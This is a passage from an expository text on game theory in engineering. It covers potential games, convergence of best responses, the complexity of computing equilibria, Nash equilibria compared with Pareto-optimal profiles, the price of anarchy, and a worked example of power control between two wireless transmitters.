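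A more basic objection is that players cannot know their own options until they know what the others have chosen. Facchinei and Kanzow quote the economist Ichiishi, who called a model of this kind a "pseudo-game" for this reason. If both users ask for 0.7 at the same moment, the model gives no result. Facchinei and Kanzow consider Ichiishi's view too limited, since some mechanism may enforce the constraint. The modeller should then say what that mechanism is. If a controller cuts back excessive requests, as in Lee's allocation game, the requests are the strategies and the game is an ordinary one.

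### A hidden single objective

When a game has a potential function Φ, which tracks every player's gain from switching alone, the players behave as if they were all maximising Φ. Dov Monderer and Lloyd Shapley developed the theory in a 1996 article, *Potential Games*, which includes a simple test. If the strategy sets are intervals and the utilities have continuous second derivatives, a potential function exists exactly when

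∂²u_i/∂x_i∂x_j = ∂²u_j/∂x_i∂x_j

for every pair of players. The left-hand side measures how much player j's strategy affects player i's marginal utility, and the right-hand side measures the reverse. A potential function exists only if these effects are equal.

On the link, the derivative of u_i with respect to x_i is 1 - S - x_i. Differentiating again with respect to x_j gives -1, and exchanging the users gives -1 as well, so the link passes. To find the potential function, the modeller needs a Φ whose derivative with respect to each x_i is 1 - S - x_i, which is the same as 1 - 2x_i minus the other users' rates. Integrating term by term gives

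Φ = (sum of x_i) - (sum of x_i^2) - (sum of x_ix_j over all pairs of users).

For two users, Φ = x_1 + x_2 - x_1^2 - x_2^2 - x_1x_2. If both users start at 1/4 and user 1 moves to its best response of 3/8, its utility rises from 8/64 to 9/64, and Φ rises from 20/64 to 21/64.

Since Φ is strictly concave, it has one maximum, where 1 - S - x_i = 0 for every user. This is the equilibrium condition, and its solution is x_i = 1/(n + 1). Welfare is

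S(1 - S) = (sum of x_i) - (sum of x_i^2) - 2(sum of x_ix_j over all pairs of users).

Welfare and the potential function differ only by the factor of 2. When two users share the link, each delays the other. Welfare includes both harms, while the potential function includes only one for each pair, so it reaches its maximum at a higher level of traffic than welfare does.

| Profile of two users | Potential | Welfare |
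|---|---|---|
| (1/2, 0) | 0.250 | 0.250 |
| (1/4, 1/4) | 0.313 | 0.250 |
| (1/3, 1/3) | 0.333 | 0.222 |
| (1/2, 1/2) | 0.250 | 0.000 |

The gap widens with more users. At the equilibrium the potential is n/(2(n + 1)), which rises towards 1/2 as n grows, while welfare falls towards zero, so a rising potential is not evidence that the system is improving. The potential function also leaves out any harm to a player that depends only on the other players' strategies, such as the relay's energy loss in the earlier example.

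The potential function provides another proof that an equilibrium exists, and this proof does not need convex strategy sets. At a profile that maximises Φ, no player can raise its utility alone, because that would raise Φ too. When the equipment offers only the rates 0.25 and 0.45, Φ is 0.3125 if both users choose the low rate, 0.3225 if they choose different rates and 0.2925 if both choose the high rate. The two profiles with different rates maximise Φ, and they are the two equilibria found earlier.

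A game can fail the test and still have a common objective. Multiplying user 1's utility by 10 makes the second derivatives -10 and -1, so the game fails. But the users' best responses are unchanged, and dividing user 1's utility by 10 restores the potential function. Game theorists call this a weighted potential game. The transmitter and the jammer have no potential function even after rescaling, because each move in their cycle makes the mover better off. A potential function would have to rise with every move and still return to its starting value, which is impossible. Most games have no potential function, but a designer who writes the utilities can choose them so that one exists.

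### Whether the players get there

A unique equilibrium is a useful prediction only if players have some way of reaching it. If they cannot work it out in advance, they might adjust to what they observe. On the link, user i's best response is (1 - S + x_i)/2, so a user can calculate it from its own rate x_i and the current quality 1 - S, if it can measure that quality, without knowing how many other users there are or what they want.

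Suppose all the users repeatedly switch to their best responses at the same time. The table shows each user's rate when everyone starts at the same rate, somewhat above the equilibrium.

| Round | Two users | Three users | Four users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.400 | 0.300 | 0.240 |
| 1 | 0.300 | 0.200 | 0.140 |
| 2 | 0.350 | 0.300 | 0.290 |
| 3 | 0.325 | 0.200 | 0.065 |
| 4 | 0.338 | 0.300 | 0.403 |
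| 5 | 0.331 | 0.200 | 0.000 |
| 6 | 0.334 | 0.300 | 0.500 |
| Equilibrium | 0.333 | 0.250 | 0.200 |

Two users settle at 1/3. Three users alternate between 0.3 and 0.2 forever. Four users overshoot by more each round, until they all alternate between sending nothing and sending 1/2. This happens because each user responds to the others' last rates and ignores that they are adjusting too. If everyone is above the equilibrium by e, each user responds to the excess from the n - 1 others by cutting its own rate to (n - 1)e/2 below the equilibrium. The distance from equilibrium therefore halves each round with two users, stays the same with three and grows by half with four. All three games pass the tests for existence and uniqueness and have a potential function, so none of those checks guarantees that simultaneous best responses converge.

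If the users take turns instead, they converge. Suppose three users start at zero. User 1 moves to 0.5, user 2 responds with 0.25 and user 3 with 0.125. After the second round they are at about 0.313, 0.281 and 0.203, and after the third at 0.258, 0.270 and 0.236. Each move raises Φ unless the user is already at its best response, and on the link Φ has only one peak. Bacci and colleagues note that this procedure is the same as the Gauss-Seidel method, which solves a system of linear equations by updating one unknown at a time.

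Bacci and colleagues report that sequential best responses also converge in supermodular games, in which players want to raise their strategies when others raise theirs. The link example works the opposite way, because a user sends less when the others send more. Bacci and colleagues know of no comparable general result for simultaneous updates, but these may work well in particular games. In the earlier merger example, each of the three price-setting sellers has a best response of (1 + (p_j + p_k)/2)/4. If all three start at a price of zero and update together, they charge 0.25, then 0.313, then 0.328, and approach the equilibrium of 1/3 without overshooting.

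Taking turns requires someone to keep order, which is awkward for thousands of independent devices. Another remedy is for everyone to move more cautiously. Bacci and colleagues describe a method that adds a penalty for changing strategy, so that user i maximises

u_i - κ(x_i - previous x_i)^2.

On the link, the user then moves only a fraction 1/(1 + κ) of the way to its best response. Three users converge for any positive κ, but ten users converge only if κ is above 7/4.

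Gradient ascent on each user's own utility behaves similarly. If each user changes its rate by η times the derivative of its utility with respect to that rate, a shared error e becomes [1 - η(n + 1)]e in the next round, which shrinks only if η is less than 2/(n + 1). Jumping straight to the best response is the same as setting η = 1/2, so it fails with three or more users. The earlier comparison with distributed optimisation used η = 1/10 to bring two users to (1/3, 1/3). That step size would work for up to 18 users and fail for 19 or more.

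Rosen proved that in a game that meets his condition, players who continuously adjust in the direction of their own gradients converge to the equilibrium from any starting point. This explains why small steps work. Real devices update at intervals, so they also need either a rough estimate of how many other devices there are or steps small enough for the largest number likely to appear.

Players can reach an equilibrium without being sophisticated. Bacci and colleagues describe an experiment that the biologist David Harper ran in 1979 with 33 ducks on a lake in Cambridge. Two people stood apart and threw bread, one at 12 pieces a minute and the other at 24. Most of the ducks first went to the faster thrower. After about a minute, roughly 11 were at the slower one and 22 at the faster one, so each duck could expect about 1.09 pieces a minute at either place. A duck that moved would have got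 1 piece a minute at the slower place or 1.04 at the faster one, so this split is an equilibrium. The ducks did not all react at the same moment, which probably helped them reach it. The counts do not show whether individual ducks had settled.

### How hard it is to compute an equilibrium

For the link, computing the equilibrium is easy because it only means solving n linear equations, but in general it can be very hard. If 30 users each choose between two rates, there are more than a billion strategy profiles, so checking them one by one soon becomes impractical. For games with a compact description, such as those in which each player's utility depends on only a few others, deciding whether there is an equilibrium in which no player randomises is NP-complete.

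If players may randomise, a finite game always has an equilibrium, so the difficulty is finding one. This problem belongs to a class called PPAD. Every problem in the class has a solution, which can be found by following a path through a huge graph from a known end to an unknown one, but the path may be exponentially long. Finding an equilibrium is PPAD-complete, which means that a fast algorithm for it would give a fast algorithm for every problem in the class.

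Finding an equilibrium can be hard even when every utility is smooth and has a single peak. In *The Computational Complexity of Multi-player Concave Games and Kakutani Fixed Points*, Papadimitriou, Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis and Zampetakis (2022) prove that finding an approximate equilibrium, from which no player can gain more than a small amount, is PPAD-complete for concave games. This holds even if every strategy is a list of numbers between fixed limits and every utility is a strongly concave polynomial of low degree. Each player in such a game always has exactly one best response, which is easy to calculate, but it is hard to find strategies that are all best responses to one another.

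These are worst-case results, and the checks above help show whether a particular game is easier. If its potential function is concave, the modeller can use standard optimisation methods to find the maximum. If Rosen's sum exceeds some fixed multiple of the squared distance between the two profiles, as it does on the link, efficient methods also exist. Papadimitriou and colleagues left open how hard the problem is for all games that meet Rosen's condition, but suspected that the problem belongs to CLS, a smaller class inside PPAD.

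A potential function that is not concave may be less helpful. In congestion games, players choose among routes or servers, and the delay on each depends on how many players choose it. Every such game has a potential function, so players who switch to better choices one at a time eventually reach an equilibrium, but the number of switches can grow exponentially with the size of the game. Finding an equilibrium in which no player randomises is complete for PLS, a class of problems that repeated local improvement can solve.

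Shared limits add the problem of choosing among equilibria. With a single limit, Hall and colleagues can describe nearly all the equilibria by varying the players' weights, so the search is usually manageable. They consider the general problem unsolved when there are several limits. For quadratic costs and linear limits, their method does most of the computation in advance by listing which limits might bind for each player and checking every combination. Even four players who share three limits may require checking 8^4, or 4,096, combinations.

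An equilibrium that is hard to compute may also be a poor prediction of how players behave. If no fast algorithm can find it, players who adjust by simple rules cannot be expected to find it quickly either, because a computer could simulate those rules. The modeller may then learn more by simulating how the players adjust than by assuming they have reached an equilibrium.

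## Comparing the equilibrium with what a single controller could reach

Once the modeller knows which equilibrium to expect, they can compare it with what a single controller could achieve by setting every variable. Multi-objective optimisation finds the controller's options using the same utilities as the game, but without requiring each player to be willing to play its part.

### How a controller chooses

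The controller discards every profile that is not Pareto optimal and uses somebody's preferences to choose among the rest. *Multi-Objective Signal Processing Optimization* (Björnson, Jorswieck and colleagues, 2014) describes two ways to do this. The network designer can compute the Pareto frontier and then choose from it, or can state a preference first and compute only the profile that best satisfies it.

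They illustrate the first approach with a mobile network whose designer chooses the number of antennas, the number of users and the transmission power in each cell. Up to about 20 megabits per second per user, the designer can raise the users' data rates and the network's energy efficiency together. Beyond that, raising each user's data rate greatly reduces efficiency. Serving more users at once raises the total data rate per square kilometre with a much smaller loss of efficiency. A designer who had fixed the importance of each objective in advance might not have noticed this difference.

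The most common way to state a preference in advance is a weighted sum. On the shared link with two users, the controller would maximise

w_1u_1 + w_2u_2 = (w_1x_1 + w_2x_2)(1 - S).

If w_1 is larger than w_2, moving traffic from user 2 to user 1 leaves S unchanged and raises the weighted sum, so the best profile is (1/2, 0). User 2 sends nothing even when the weights are 0.501 and 0.499. With equal weights, every split of a total of 1/2 is equally good. Therefore, no choice of weights gives a unique best profile in which both users send traffic.

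This happens because the link's frontier, u_1 + u_2 = 1/4, is a straight line. Emmerich and Deutz (2024), in *Multicriteria Optimization and Decision Making*, explain that weighted sums work well when the frontier bulges outwards, but can miss Pareto optimal profiles where it curves inwards. For example, suppose the link's equipment offers only the rates 0, 0.3 and 0.5. If both users send 0.3, each gets 0.12, and no other available profile gives one user more without giving the other less. If one user sends 0.5 and the other sends nothing, the sender gets 0.25. No choice of weights selects the shared profile, because giving the link to the user with the larger weight scores at least 0.125(w_1 + w_2), while sharing it scores 0.12(w_1 + w_2).

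Another method maximises one objective and sets a minimum for each of the others. Suppose user 2's utility must be at least 1/16. Since the two utilities cannot add up to more than 1/4, user 1 can get at most 3/16. This requires a total rate of 1/2 and a utility of exactly 1/16 for user 2, so the rates are (3/8, 1/8). Raising the minimum from 0 to 1/4 traces the whole frontier. The method also finds the shared profile on the limited equipment, for instance with a minimum of 0.11.

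Floors also have drawbacks. If two profiles give user 1 the same utility and both meet user 2's floor, the computer may return the one that is worse for user 2, so the controller has to break such ties. The number of problems to solve also grows quickly with the number of users. With ten users and ten possible floors for each of nine of them, tracing the frontier means solving a billion problems.

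A controller can also maximise the smaller of u_1/w_1 and u_2/w_2, which means fixing the ratio of the utilities and increasing both as far as possible. With weights of 3 and 1, this again gives (3/8, 1/8). Björnson and colleagues recommend this approach when computing time matters, because it needs only a quick way to check whether a given combination of utilities is attainable. All of these methods still require someone to judge what the weights or the floor should be.

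### The two first-order conditions

Derivatives show exactly how the controller's problem differs from the players'. Consider profiles in which no strategy is at the edge of its set. At an equilibrium,

∂u_i/∂x_i = 0 for every player i.

At a Pareto optimal profile, there are weights λ_1, ..., λ_n, none negative and not all zero, such that

λ_1 ∂u_1/∂x_j + ... + λ_n ∂u_n/∂x_j = 0 for every variable x_j.

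The weights must be the same for every variable. If no such weights exist, some small change to the whole profile raises every player's utility.

On the link, the second condition can hold only if the weights are equal and the total is 1/2. The table compares the equilibrium with the profile selected under the floor of 1/16.

| Derivative | At (1/3, 1/3) | At (3/8, 1/8) |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of x_1 on user 1 | 0 | 1/8 |
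| Effect of x_1 on user 2 | -1/3 | -1/8 |
| Sum for x_1 | -1/3 | 0 |
| Effect of x_2 on user 2 | 0 | 3/8 |
| Effect of x_2 on user 1 | -1/3 | -3/8 |
| Sum for x_2 | -1/3 | 0 |

At the equilibrium, the derivative of each user's payoff with respect to the amount it sends is zero, so to first order, a small change in that amount affects only the other user's payoff. At the controller's profile, each user would still gain by sending slightly more, but to first order the harm to the other user would exactly offset that gain.

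The second condition can also be used to improve an equilibrium. *Cooperation and Competition Strategies in Multi-objective Shape Optimization* (Minelli, Salah El Din and colleagues, 2013) uses an algorithm by Jean-Antoine Désidéri that finds the shortest weighted average of the objectives' gradients. Unless this average is zero, it gives a direction that improves every objective. At the link's equilibrium the users' gradients are (0, -1/3) and (-1/3, 0), and the shortest average is (-1/6, -1/6), so both users should send less. Repeating this with small enough steps leads to (1/4, 1/4), where the average is zero and the algorithm stops.

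### When the cross effects do no damage

For two players at an interior equilibrium, the controller's condition reduces to λ_2 ∂u_2/∂x_1 = 0 and λ_1 ∂u_1/∂x_2 = 0. At least one weight is positive, so if both derivatives are nonzero, these conditions cannot both hold and the equilibrium is not Pareto optimal.

Cross effects can be zero at the equilibrium without being zero everywhere. In the earlier variant of the link where each user also gains x_j/3 from the other's traffic, this benefit cancels the congestion exactly when each user sends 1/3, as both do at the equilibrium, which is Pareto optimal.

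An equilibrium can also be Pareto optimal when one player affects the other but not the reverse. Suppose a factory chooses its output x_1 and has payoff -(x_1 - 1)^2, while a fishery downstream chooses x_2 and has payoff -x_2^2 - x_1. The equilibrium is (1, 0). It is Pareto optimal because the fishery can gain only if x_1 falls, and any change in x_1 would lower the factory's payoff. But halving the output would lower the factory's payoff by 1/4 and raise the fishery's by 1/2, so the equilibrium does not maximise welfare.

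With three or more players, harm to one can offset a benefit to another. Let three players sit in a circle, and let each one's variable help the next player and hurt the previous one by the same amount:

u_1 = -x_1^2 + x_3 - x_2,

and similarly for the others. Everyone chooses zero at the equilibrium. The cross effects are all 1 or -1, but they cancel in the sum of utilities, which is highest at zero. The balance is delicate. If one of the benefits were 1.1 instead of 1, no set of weights would satisfy the condition for all three variables, and the equilibrium would no longer be Pareto optimal.

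### How typical inefficiency is

Dubey proved in *Inefficiency of Nash Equilibria* (working paper 1983, journal article 1986) that such fragility is the rule. In almost all games with smooth utilities, an equilibrium can be Pareto optimal only if at least one player is at a corner of its strategy set, which for a single variable means one end of its range. "Almost all" means that an arbitrarily small change to the utilities can remove any exception, and that sufficiently small changes to any other game never create one.

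An interior equilibrium is usually not Pareto optimal. With two players and one variable each, it must satisfy two equations in two unknowns, which usually leaves only isolated points. Pareto optimality adds a third equation, that the product of the two cross effects is zero, and an isolated point will satisfy it only by coincidence.

Dubey illustrates the theorem with players who each want the profile to be close to their own ideal point. For instance, two people might share an office in which person 1 sets the heating x and person 2 sets the lighting y, both from 0 to 1. Person 1's ideal is (0.2, 0.4) and person 2's is (0.8, 0.6), and each person's utility is minus the squared distance from their ideal. Each person sets the variable they control to their ideal value, so the equilibrium is (0.2, 0.6), with utilities of -0.04 and -0.36. The Pareto optimal profiles lie on the straight line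 between the two ideals. At (0.26, 0.42) on this line, the utilities are -0.004 and -0.324, so both people are better off than at the equilibrium.

The exception for corners matters in practice. If both people want more heat than the system can supply, person 1 turns the heating to its maximum and person 2 sets the lighting to their ideal. Person 2 then gets the best available result, so the equilibrium is Pareto optimal, and it remains so if either person's ideal changes slightly.

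In finite games with mixed strategies, a corner is a choice that a player makes with certainty. The theorem therefore suggests that equilibria in which everyone randomises are usually inefficient. The game between the transmitter and the jammer is an exception, because their utilities always add up to 1 and so every profile is Pareto optimal. The exception disappears if the jammer gets 1.1 instead of 1 for blocking channel A. At the new equilibrium, the transmitter uses A about 48 per cent of the time and the jammer still chooses each channel half the time. Both would gain slightly if they both chose A a little more often.

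When every player makes a definite choice, the theorem does not rule out an efficient equilibrium. *Cooperation and self-interest*, a study of finite games, draws every payoff independently at random. With two players and two choices each, only the profile in which both players switch could be better for both. Each player's equilibrium payoff is the larger of two random numbers, so the player's payoff when both switch, a third random number, exceeds it with probability 1/3. Both players therefore prefer that profile with probability 1/9.

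Dubey's theorem also does not show how much the players lose. If the two ideals in the office were (0.5, 0.5) and (0.51, 0.51), the equilibrium would still be inefficient, but each person would be within 0.0001 of their highest possible utility.

### Why a Pareto optimal profile is usually no prediction

At every Pareto optimal profile on the link, at least one user can gain by sending more. The total at these profiles is 1/2, so the derivative of user i's utility with respect to x_i is 1/2 - x_i, which is positive unless user i sends the entire total. At (1/2, 0), user 1 cannot gain by changing x_1, but user 2 can raise its utility from 0 to 1/16 by sending 1/4, which halves user 1's utility.

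Many Pareto optimal profiles are also worse for one user than the equilibrium. For example, user 2 is worse off at (3/8, 1/8) and would refuse it. The Pareto optimal profiles that leave neither user worse off than the equilibrium are those in which each sends between 2/9 and 5/18. Users who can make binding agreements might settle on one of these, and choosing among them is a bargaining problem.

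### Equilibria as solutions of an optimisation problem

Although the two solution concepts differ, a modeller can use multi-objective methods to find equilibria by changing what counts as an improvement. Feinstein and Rudloff (2021), in *Characterizing and Computing the Set of Nash Equilibria via Vector Optimization*, compare two profiles only if at most one player's strategy differs, and then only by that player's utility. The equilibria are exactly the profiles that no other profile beats in this comparison.

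Successive improvements in this sense can leave every user worse off. Starting from (1/4, 1/4) on the link, user 1 improves its utility by moving to 3/8, and user 2 then improves its own by moving to 5/16. Their utilities are now about 0.117 and 0.098, down from 0.125 each. The method does not detect this loss because it never compares the first profile with the last, in which both strategies have changed.

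Feinstein and Rudloff set up a separate problem for each player so that standard software can be used. For user 1 of the link, the problem would be to minimise x_2, -x_2 and -u_1 as three separate objectives. A profile can be dominated only by one with the same x_2, because any other is worse on either x_2 or -x_2. The solutions are therefore user 1's best responses, the line x_1 = (1 - x_2)/2. User 2's problem gives another line, and the two cross at the equilibrium, (1/3, 1/3).

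The method's main advantage is that it finds all the equilibria. In one example, two players each choose between 0 and 1, and each sets its own probability of choosing 1. Player 1 wants the choices to match, and player 2 wants its probability to be as close as possible to player 1's. The two sets of best responses meet at three equilibria, where both probabilities are 0, both are 1/2 or both are 1. In another example, with linear costs and limits, the equilibria include entire line segments, which a method that stops at the first equilibrium would miss.

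Existing algorithms can solve the linear cases exactly, but other convex games require approximation. *Approximating the set of Nash equilibria for convex games* (2023) points out that many multi-objective methods could return any allowed profile here, because they accept weakly Pareto optimal points. A point is weakly Pareto optimal if no other point is strictly better on every objective. Every allowed profile meets this condition, because no other profile can have both a smaller x_2 and a smaller -x_2.

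### Artificial players in engineering design

Engineers sometimes turn a single designer's problem into a game. Sefrioui and Périaux (2000), in *Nash genetic algorithms*, proposed this as an alternative way to handle several objectives. The designer assigns each objective to an artificial player, divides the design variables among the players and computes an equilibrium. This avoids choosing weights, and it avoids computing the whole Pareto frontier, which can take a great deal of computation when each evaluation requires an airflow simulation. But the designer has to decide which player controls each variable. Aboulaich, Habbal and Moussaid (2010), in *Split of an Optimization Variable in Game Theory*, call this the main difficulty of the approach.

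In the office example, much depends on how control of x and y is split. Suppose a single designer sets both and wants to minimise the squared distances from (x, y) to (0.2, 0.4) and to (0.8, 0.6).

| Player 1 controls | Player 2 controls | Equilibrium | Cost 1 | Cost 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x | y | (0.2, 0.6) | 0.04 | 0.36 |
| y | x | (0.8, 0.4) | 0.36 | 0.04 |
| Movement along the line between the targets | Movement across that line | (0.2, 0.4) | 0.00 | 0.40 |

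The objectives are the same in all three rows. Only the last equilibrium is Pareto optimal, and it ignores the second objective. The designer could have achieved a cost of 0.10 on both objectives by choosing (0.5, 0.5) directly.

Aboulaich and colleagues let an algorithm adjust how the variables are split between the two players, and allow the players to share control of a variable. In one test with seven variables, the resulting equilibrium was on the Pareto frontier. In another with fifty variables, the best equilibrium was close to the frontier but not on it, and it favoured the second objective.

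Désidéri's method suits designs in which one objective matters most. Minelli and colleagues apply it to a supersonic business jet to reduce the sonic boom without adding much drag. They first minimise the main objective alone. Then they measure how steeply it rises in each direction from its minimum, and give the second player the directions in which it rises least. Finally, they increase the second objective's influence, ε, gradually from 0 to 1. For small ε, the main objective worsens only in proportion to ε^2.

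In a test problem with four variables, the second objective improved until ε reached about 0.49. Raising ε further, which gives the second player more influence, made both objectives worse. Minelli and colleagues therefore combine the game with the algorithm that improves all objectives together, which can move the design from the equilibrium back to the frontier.

Artificial players can be useful even with a single objective. *Coupling Local and Global Shape Optimization in Aerodynamic Design* describes a wing design problem where the aim was to minimise drag while maintaining lift. Optimising all the variables at once failed because the problem had many local optima, and a game in which each player controlled a group of variables gave the best result. The players in these methods have no interests of their own, so if the equilibrium is poor, the designer can change how the variables are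 split between them, which nobody can do with independent firms or users.

### What the price of anarchy measures and what it hides

The price of anarchy is the ratio of the cost at equilibrium to the lowest cost a controller could reach. Its best-known application is to traffic in which drivers choose their own routes. Suppose very many drivers, each a negligible share of the traffic, can take either a wide road that always takes 1 hour or a narrow road that takes as many hours as the fraction of traffic on it. At equilibrium everyone takes the narrow road, because it is never slower than the wide one, and the average time is 1 hour. A controller would send half the traffic along each road, for an average of 3/4 of an hour. The price of anarchy is therefore 1 divided by 3/4, or 4/3.

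Roughgarden and Tardos proved in 2002 that it is never lower than this, in a network of any size, if the delay on every road is a constant plus a multiple of its traffic, with neither number negative. A short proof compares the equilibrium traffic y_e on each road e with the controller's traffic z_e. Let the delay be a_e + b_ey_e. Drivers at the equilibrium already use the quickest routes, so at the equilibrium delays the controller's routes would take at least as long in total:

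sum of y_e(a_e + b_ey_e) ≤ sum of z_e(a_e + b_ey_e).

The right-hand side equals the controller's total time plus the sum of b_e z_e(y_e - z_e). Since z_e(y_e - z_e) is never more than y_e^2/4, this sum is at most a quarter of the equilibrium's total time. The equilibrium's total time is therefore at most the controller's plus a quarter of itself, so it is at most 4/3 of the controller's.

The bound depends on delay being a linear function of traffic. If the travel time on the narrow road, in hours, is instead the tenth power of its share of the traffic, everyone still uses that road at the equilibrium, but a controller could reduce the average time to about 0.28 hours by sending about a fifth of the traffic along the other road.

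The guarantee also depends on a fixed amount of traffic. Quality on the shared link also falls linearly, but users there choose how much to send, and the price of anarchy drops to 0.04 with a hundred users. Welfare in this case is the benefit users have left after congestion. Changing the rules of access can restore a guarantee. *Efficiency Loss in a Network Resource Allocation Game* (Johari and Tsitsiklis, 2004) proves that when users share one resource and anticipate how their actions affect its price, they keep at least 3/4 of the maximum total utility.

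A guarantee of 3/4 describes the worst network, so it may be a poor estimate for a particular one. If the wide road took 2 hours instead of 1, a controller would also send everyone down the narrow road, and the equilibrium would be as good as the controller's allocation.

The ratio also does not show who bears the loss. On the link, it is the same whether the controller would replace the equilibrium with (1/4, 1/4), which helps both users, or with (1/2, 0), which leaves user 2 with nothing.

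Finally, the ratio compares the equilibrium only with the best use of the same network, so it cannot show whether the network itself is a good one. In Braess's paradox, a standard example, traffic has two routes, each with one road that takes 1 hour and one whose travel time in hours equals the fraction of drivers using it. Half the drivers take each route and everyone needs 1.5 hours, which is the best a controller could achieve. If an instantaneous shortcut is then built to connect the two roads whose travel time depends on traffic, everyone uses both of those roads and needs 2 hours. The price of anarchy falls from 1 to 3/4, although the drivers are no more selfish than before. A planner who looked only at the new ratio would know that travel times could be shorter, but not that closing the shortcut would be enough to shorten them.

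## A complete example with two transmitters on one channel

In radio power control, a modeller can work through every step, from listing the players to making the comparison with a controller. Two transmitters share a channel. Each sends to its own receiver and sets only its own power. More power makes a signal easier to receive, but it drains the battery and interferes with the other receiver. Bacci and colleagues use this case throughout their lecture note, first with two power levels and then with a continuous range.

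Whether a receiver can decode a message depends on the signal-to-interference-plus-noise ratio. This compares the strength of the wanted signal at the receiver with the combined strength of the other transmitter's signal and the background noise. For receiver i it is

γ_i = Γh_ii x_i / (σ² + h_ij x_j),

where x_i is transmitter i's power, x_j is the other transmitter's power and σ² is the noise power. The gain h_ij converts transmitter j's power into the strength at which it reaches receiver i. The processing gain Γ measures how far the receiver can lift the wanted signal above everything else. Raising x_i increases γ_i and reduces γ_j, so each transmitter's power harms the other.

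### Each transmitter is on or off

In the first version, a transmitter either sends at a fixed power p or stays idle. Sending costs c, and a message that gets through is worth t, which is much larger than c. A message gets through if the ratio reaches a required minimum.

Transmitter 1 is far from both receivers and transmitter 2 is near them. The power p is just enough for the far transmitter to succeed when it sends alone, so it fails if the near one also sends. The near transmitter succeeds whether or not the far one sends, if its signal arrives strongly enough. For example, if the required ratio and the processing gain are both 4, the near transmitter's signal must arrive more than twice as strong as the far one's.

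With t = 10 and c = 1, the payoff matrix is as follows. Each cell gives the far transmitter's utility, then the near one's.

| | Near idle | Near on |
|---|---|---|
| Far idle | 0, 0 | 0, 9 |
| Far on | 9, 0 | -1, 9 |

The near transmitter gets 9 by sending and 0 by staying idle, whatever the far one does. Staying idle is therefore a strictly dominated strategy, meaning that another strategy is always better. If the far transmitter knows these utilities, it expects the near one to send. It would then get -1 by sending and 0 by staying idle, so it stays idle. Eliminating dominated strategies leaves a single profile, which is the only equilibrium.

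This equilibrium is Pareto optimal and its welfare of 9 is the highest possible, so the price of anarchy is 1. But the far transmitter never gets to send anything.

Now suppose that transmitter 1 moves closer, so that all the gains are equal, and that p is again just enough for a lone transmitter. If both send, both fail.

| | Transmitter 2 idle | Transmitter 2 on |
|---|---|---|
| Transmitter 1 idle | 0, 0 | 0, 9 |
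| Transmitter 1 on | 9, 0 | -1, -1 |

Neither strategy is dominated any more, because the best response to "on" is "idle" and the best response to "idle" is "on". The game has two equilibria without randomising, and in each exactly one transmitter sends. In a third equilibrium, each transmitter sends with probability 0.9. Sending then yields 0.1 × 9 - 0.9 × 1 = 0 on average, the same as staying idle, and the two collide 81 per cent of the time.

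Nothing in the utilities determines which transmitter will send. Bacci and colleagues suggest an arbitrator, which leads to a correlated equilibrium. For example, a base station could toss a fair coin and announce which transmitter may send. The other transmitter would lose 1 by sending, and the named one has a free channel, so both follow the announcement. Each gets 4.5 on average. Both transmitters must be able to observe the signal, but nobody has to enforce it.

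### Bits per joule and the target ratio

At most one transmitter succeeds at any of these equilibria. Bacci and colleagues attribute this to the choice between only two power levels, but the power limit matters too. A transmitter using power p can only just succeed alone, so any interference makes it fail, and allowing intermediate powers would not help. The second version allows any power from 0 to 5σ², more than three times what either transmitter would use alone.

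It also has a different utility, the number of bits that arrive per joule of energy. This is throughput in bits per second divided by power in joules per second. Meshkati, Poor and Schwartz (2007), in *Energy-Efficient Resource Allocation in Wireless Networks*, recommend it for battery-powered terminals when saving energy matters more than a high throughput. For packets of 20 bits, the lecture note approximates the fraction that arrive intact by

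f(γ) = (1 - e^(-γ))^20,

so the utility is u_i = t f(γ_i)/x_i, where t is now the communication rate. The approximation makes f(0) = 0, which Meshkati and colleagues explain is necessary to stop the utility from becoming infinite at zero power. A real receiver could guess all 20 bits correctly about once in a million attempts. If the formula counted those lucky guesses, the best strategy would be to send nothing and wait for them.

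While the other transmitter's power stays fixed, γ_i is proportional to x_i, so maximising f(γ_i)/x_i means maximising f(γ_i)/γ_i. The derivative is zero when

γf'(γ) = f(γ).

For this f, the condition simplifies to e^γ = 1 + 20γ. At γ = 4.5 the left side is 90.0 and the right side is 91.0, and they are equal at about γ = 4.514.

| Ratio γ | Packets that arrive | f(γ)/γ |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 36% | 0.120 |
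| 4.514 | 80% | 0.178 |
| 8 | 99% | 0.124 |

Too many packets fail below the target, while more power above it brings few extra packets. The target depends on the packet length but not on the gains or the interference. For 100-bit packets, it would be about 6.5.

A transmitter's best response is the power that achieves the target ratio, or the maximum power if the target is out of reach. To find it, the transmitter multiplies its current power by 4.514/γ_i, where γ_i is the current ratio its receiver reports, so it doesn't need to know the gains or the other transmitter's power.

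### The equilibrium by hand

In the published example, the gains are h_11 = 0.75, h_12 = 0.5, h_21 = 0.25 and h_22 = 1, and the processing gain is 4. With powers in multiples of σ², the ratios are

γ_1 = 3x_1/(1 + 0.5x_2) and γ_2 = 4x_2/(1 + 0.25x_1).

Setting both equal to 4.514 gives the best responses:

x_1 = 1.505 + 0.752x_2 and x_2 = 1.129 + 0.282x_1.

Substituting the second equation into the first gives x_1 = 2.354 + 0.212x_1, so x_1 = 2.99 and x_2 = 1.97. The two lines cross only once, so the equilibrium is unique. About 80 per cent of each transmitter's packets arrive, and the utilities of transmitters 1 and 2, in multiples of t/σ², are 0.269 and 0.407. Transmitter 1 has a weaker channel and more interference, so it needs about 1.5 times as much power as transmitter 2 to reach the same ratio.

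Each transmitter raises its power when the other does, and simultaneous best responses converge without overshooting, as they did for the price-setting sellers. Starting from zero, the powers rise to (1.50, 1.13), then (2.35, 1.55), then (2.67, 1.79).

If the processing gain were 2 instead of 4, the same response would drive both transmitters to the maximum power of 5, because neither could reach its target. Only about 8 per cent of transmitter 1's packets would then arrive.

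### What a controller would choose

A controller that maximised welfare would set the powers to 2.20 and 1.55, giving utilities of 0.278 and 0.446. Both utilities are higher than at the equilibrium, and the price of anarchy is about 0.93.

As on the shared link, both players gain if they both cut back, and a 10 per cent cut in power from the equilibrium raises their utilities to about 0.281 and 0.422. Meshkati and colleagues report that when many users send to one base station, they also all gain if they reduce their power together.

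The controller's profile is better only in bits per joule. The share of packets that arrive falls from 80 per cent for both transmitters at the equilibrium to 61 per cent for transmitter 1 and 69 per cent for transmitter 2. Owners who cared mainly about speed would prefer the equilibrium, so a modeller should check that the owners care more about saving energy before recommending the lower powers.

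The transmitters would not stay at the controller's profile by themselves. Transmitter 1 could raise its power to 2.67 and get 0.300, and transmitter 2 could raise its power to 1.75 and get 0.459. Bacci and colleagues describe three remedies that still let each transmitter set its own power.

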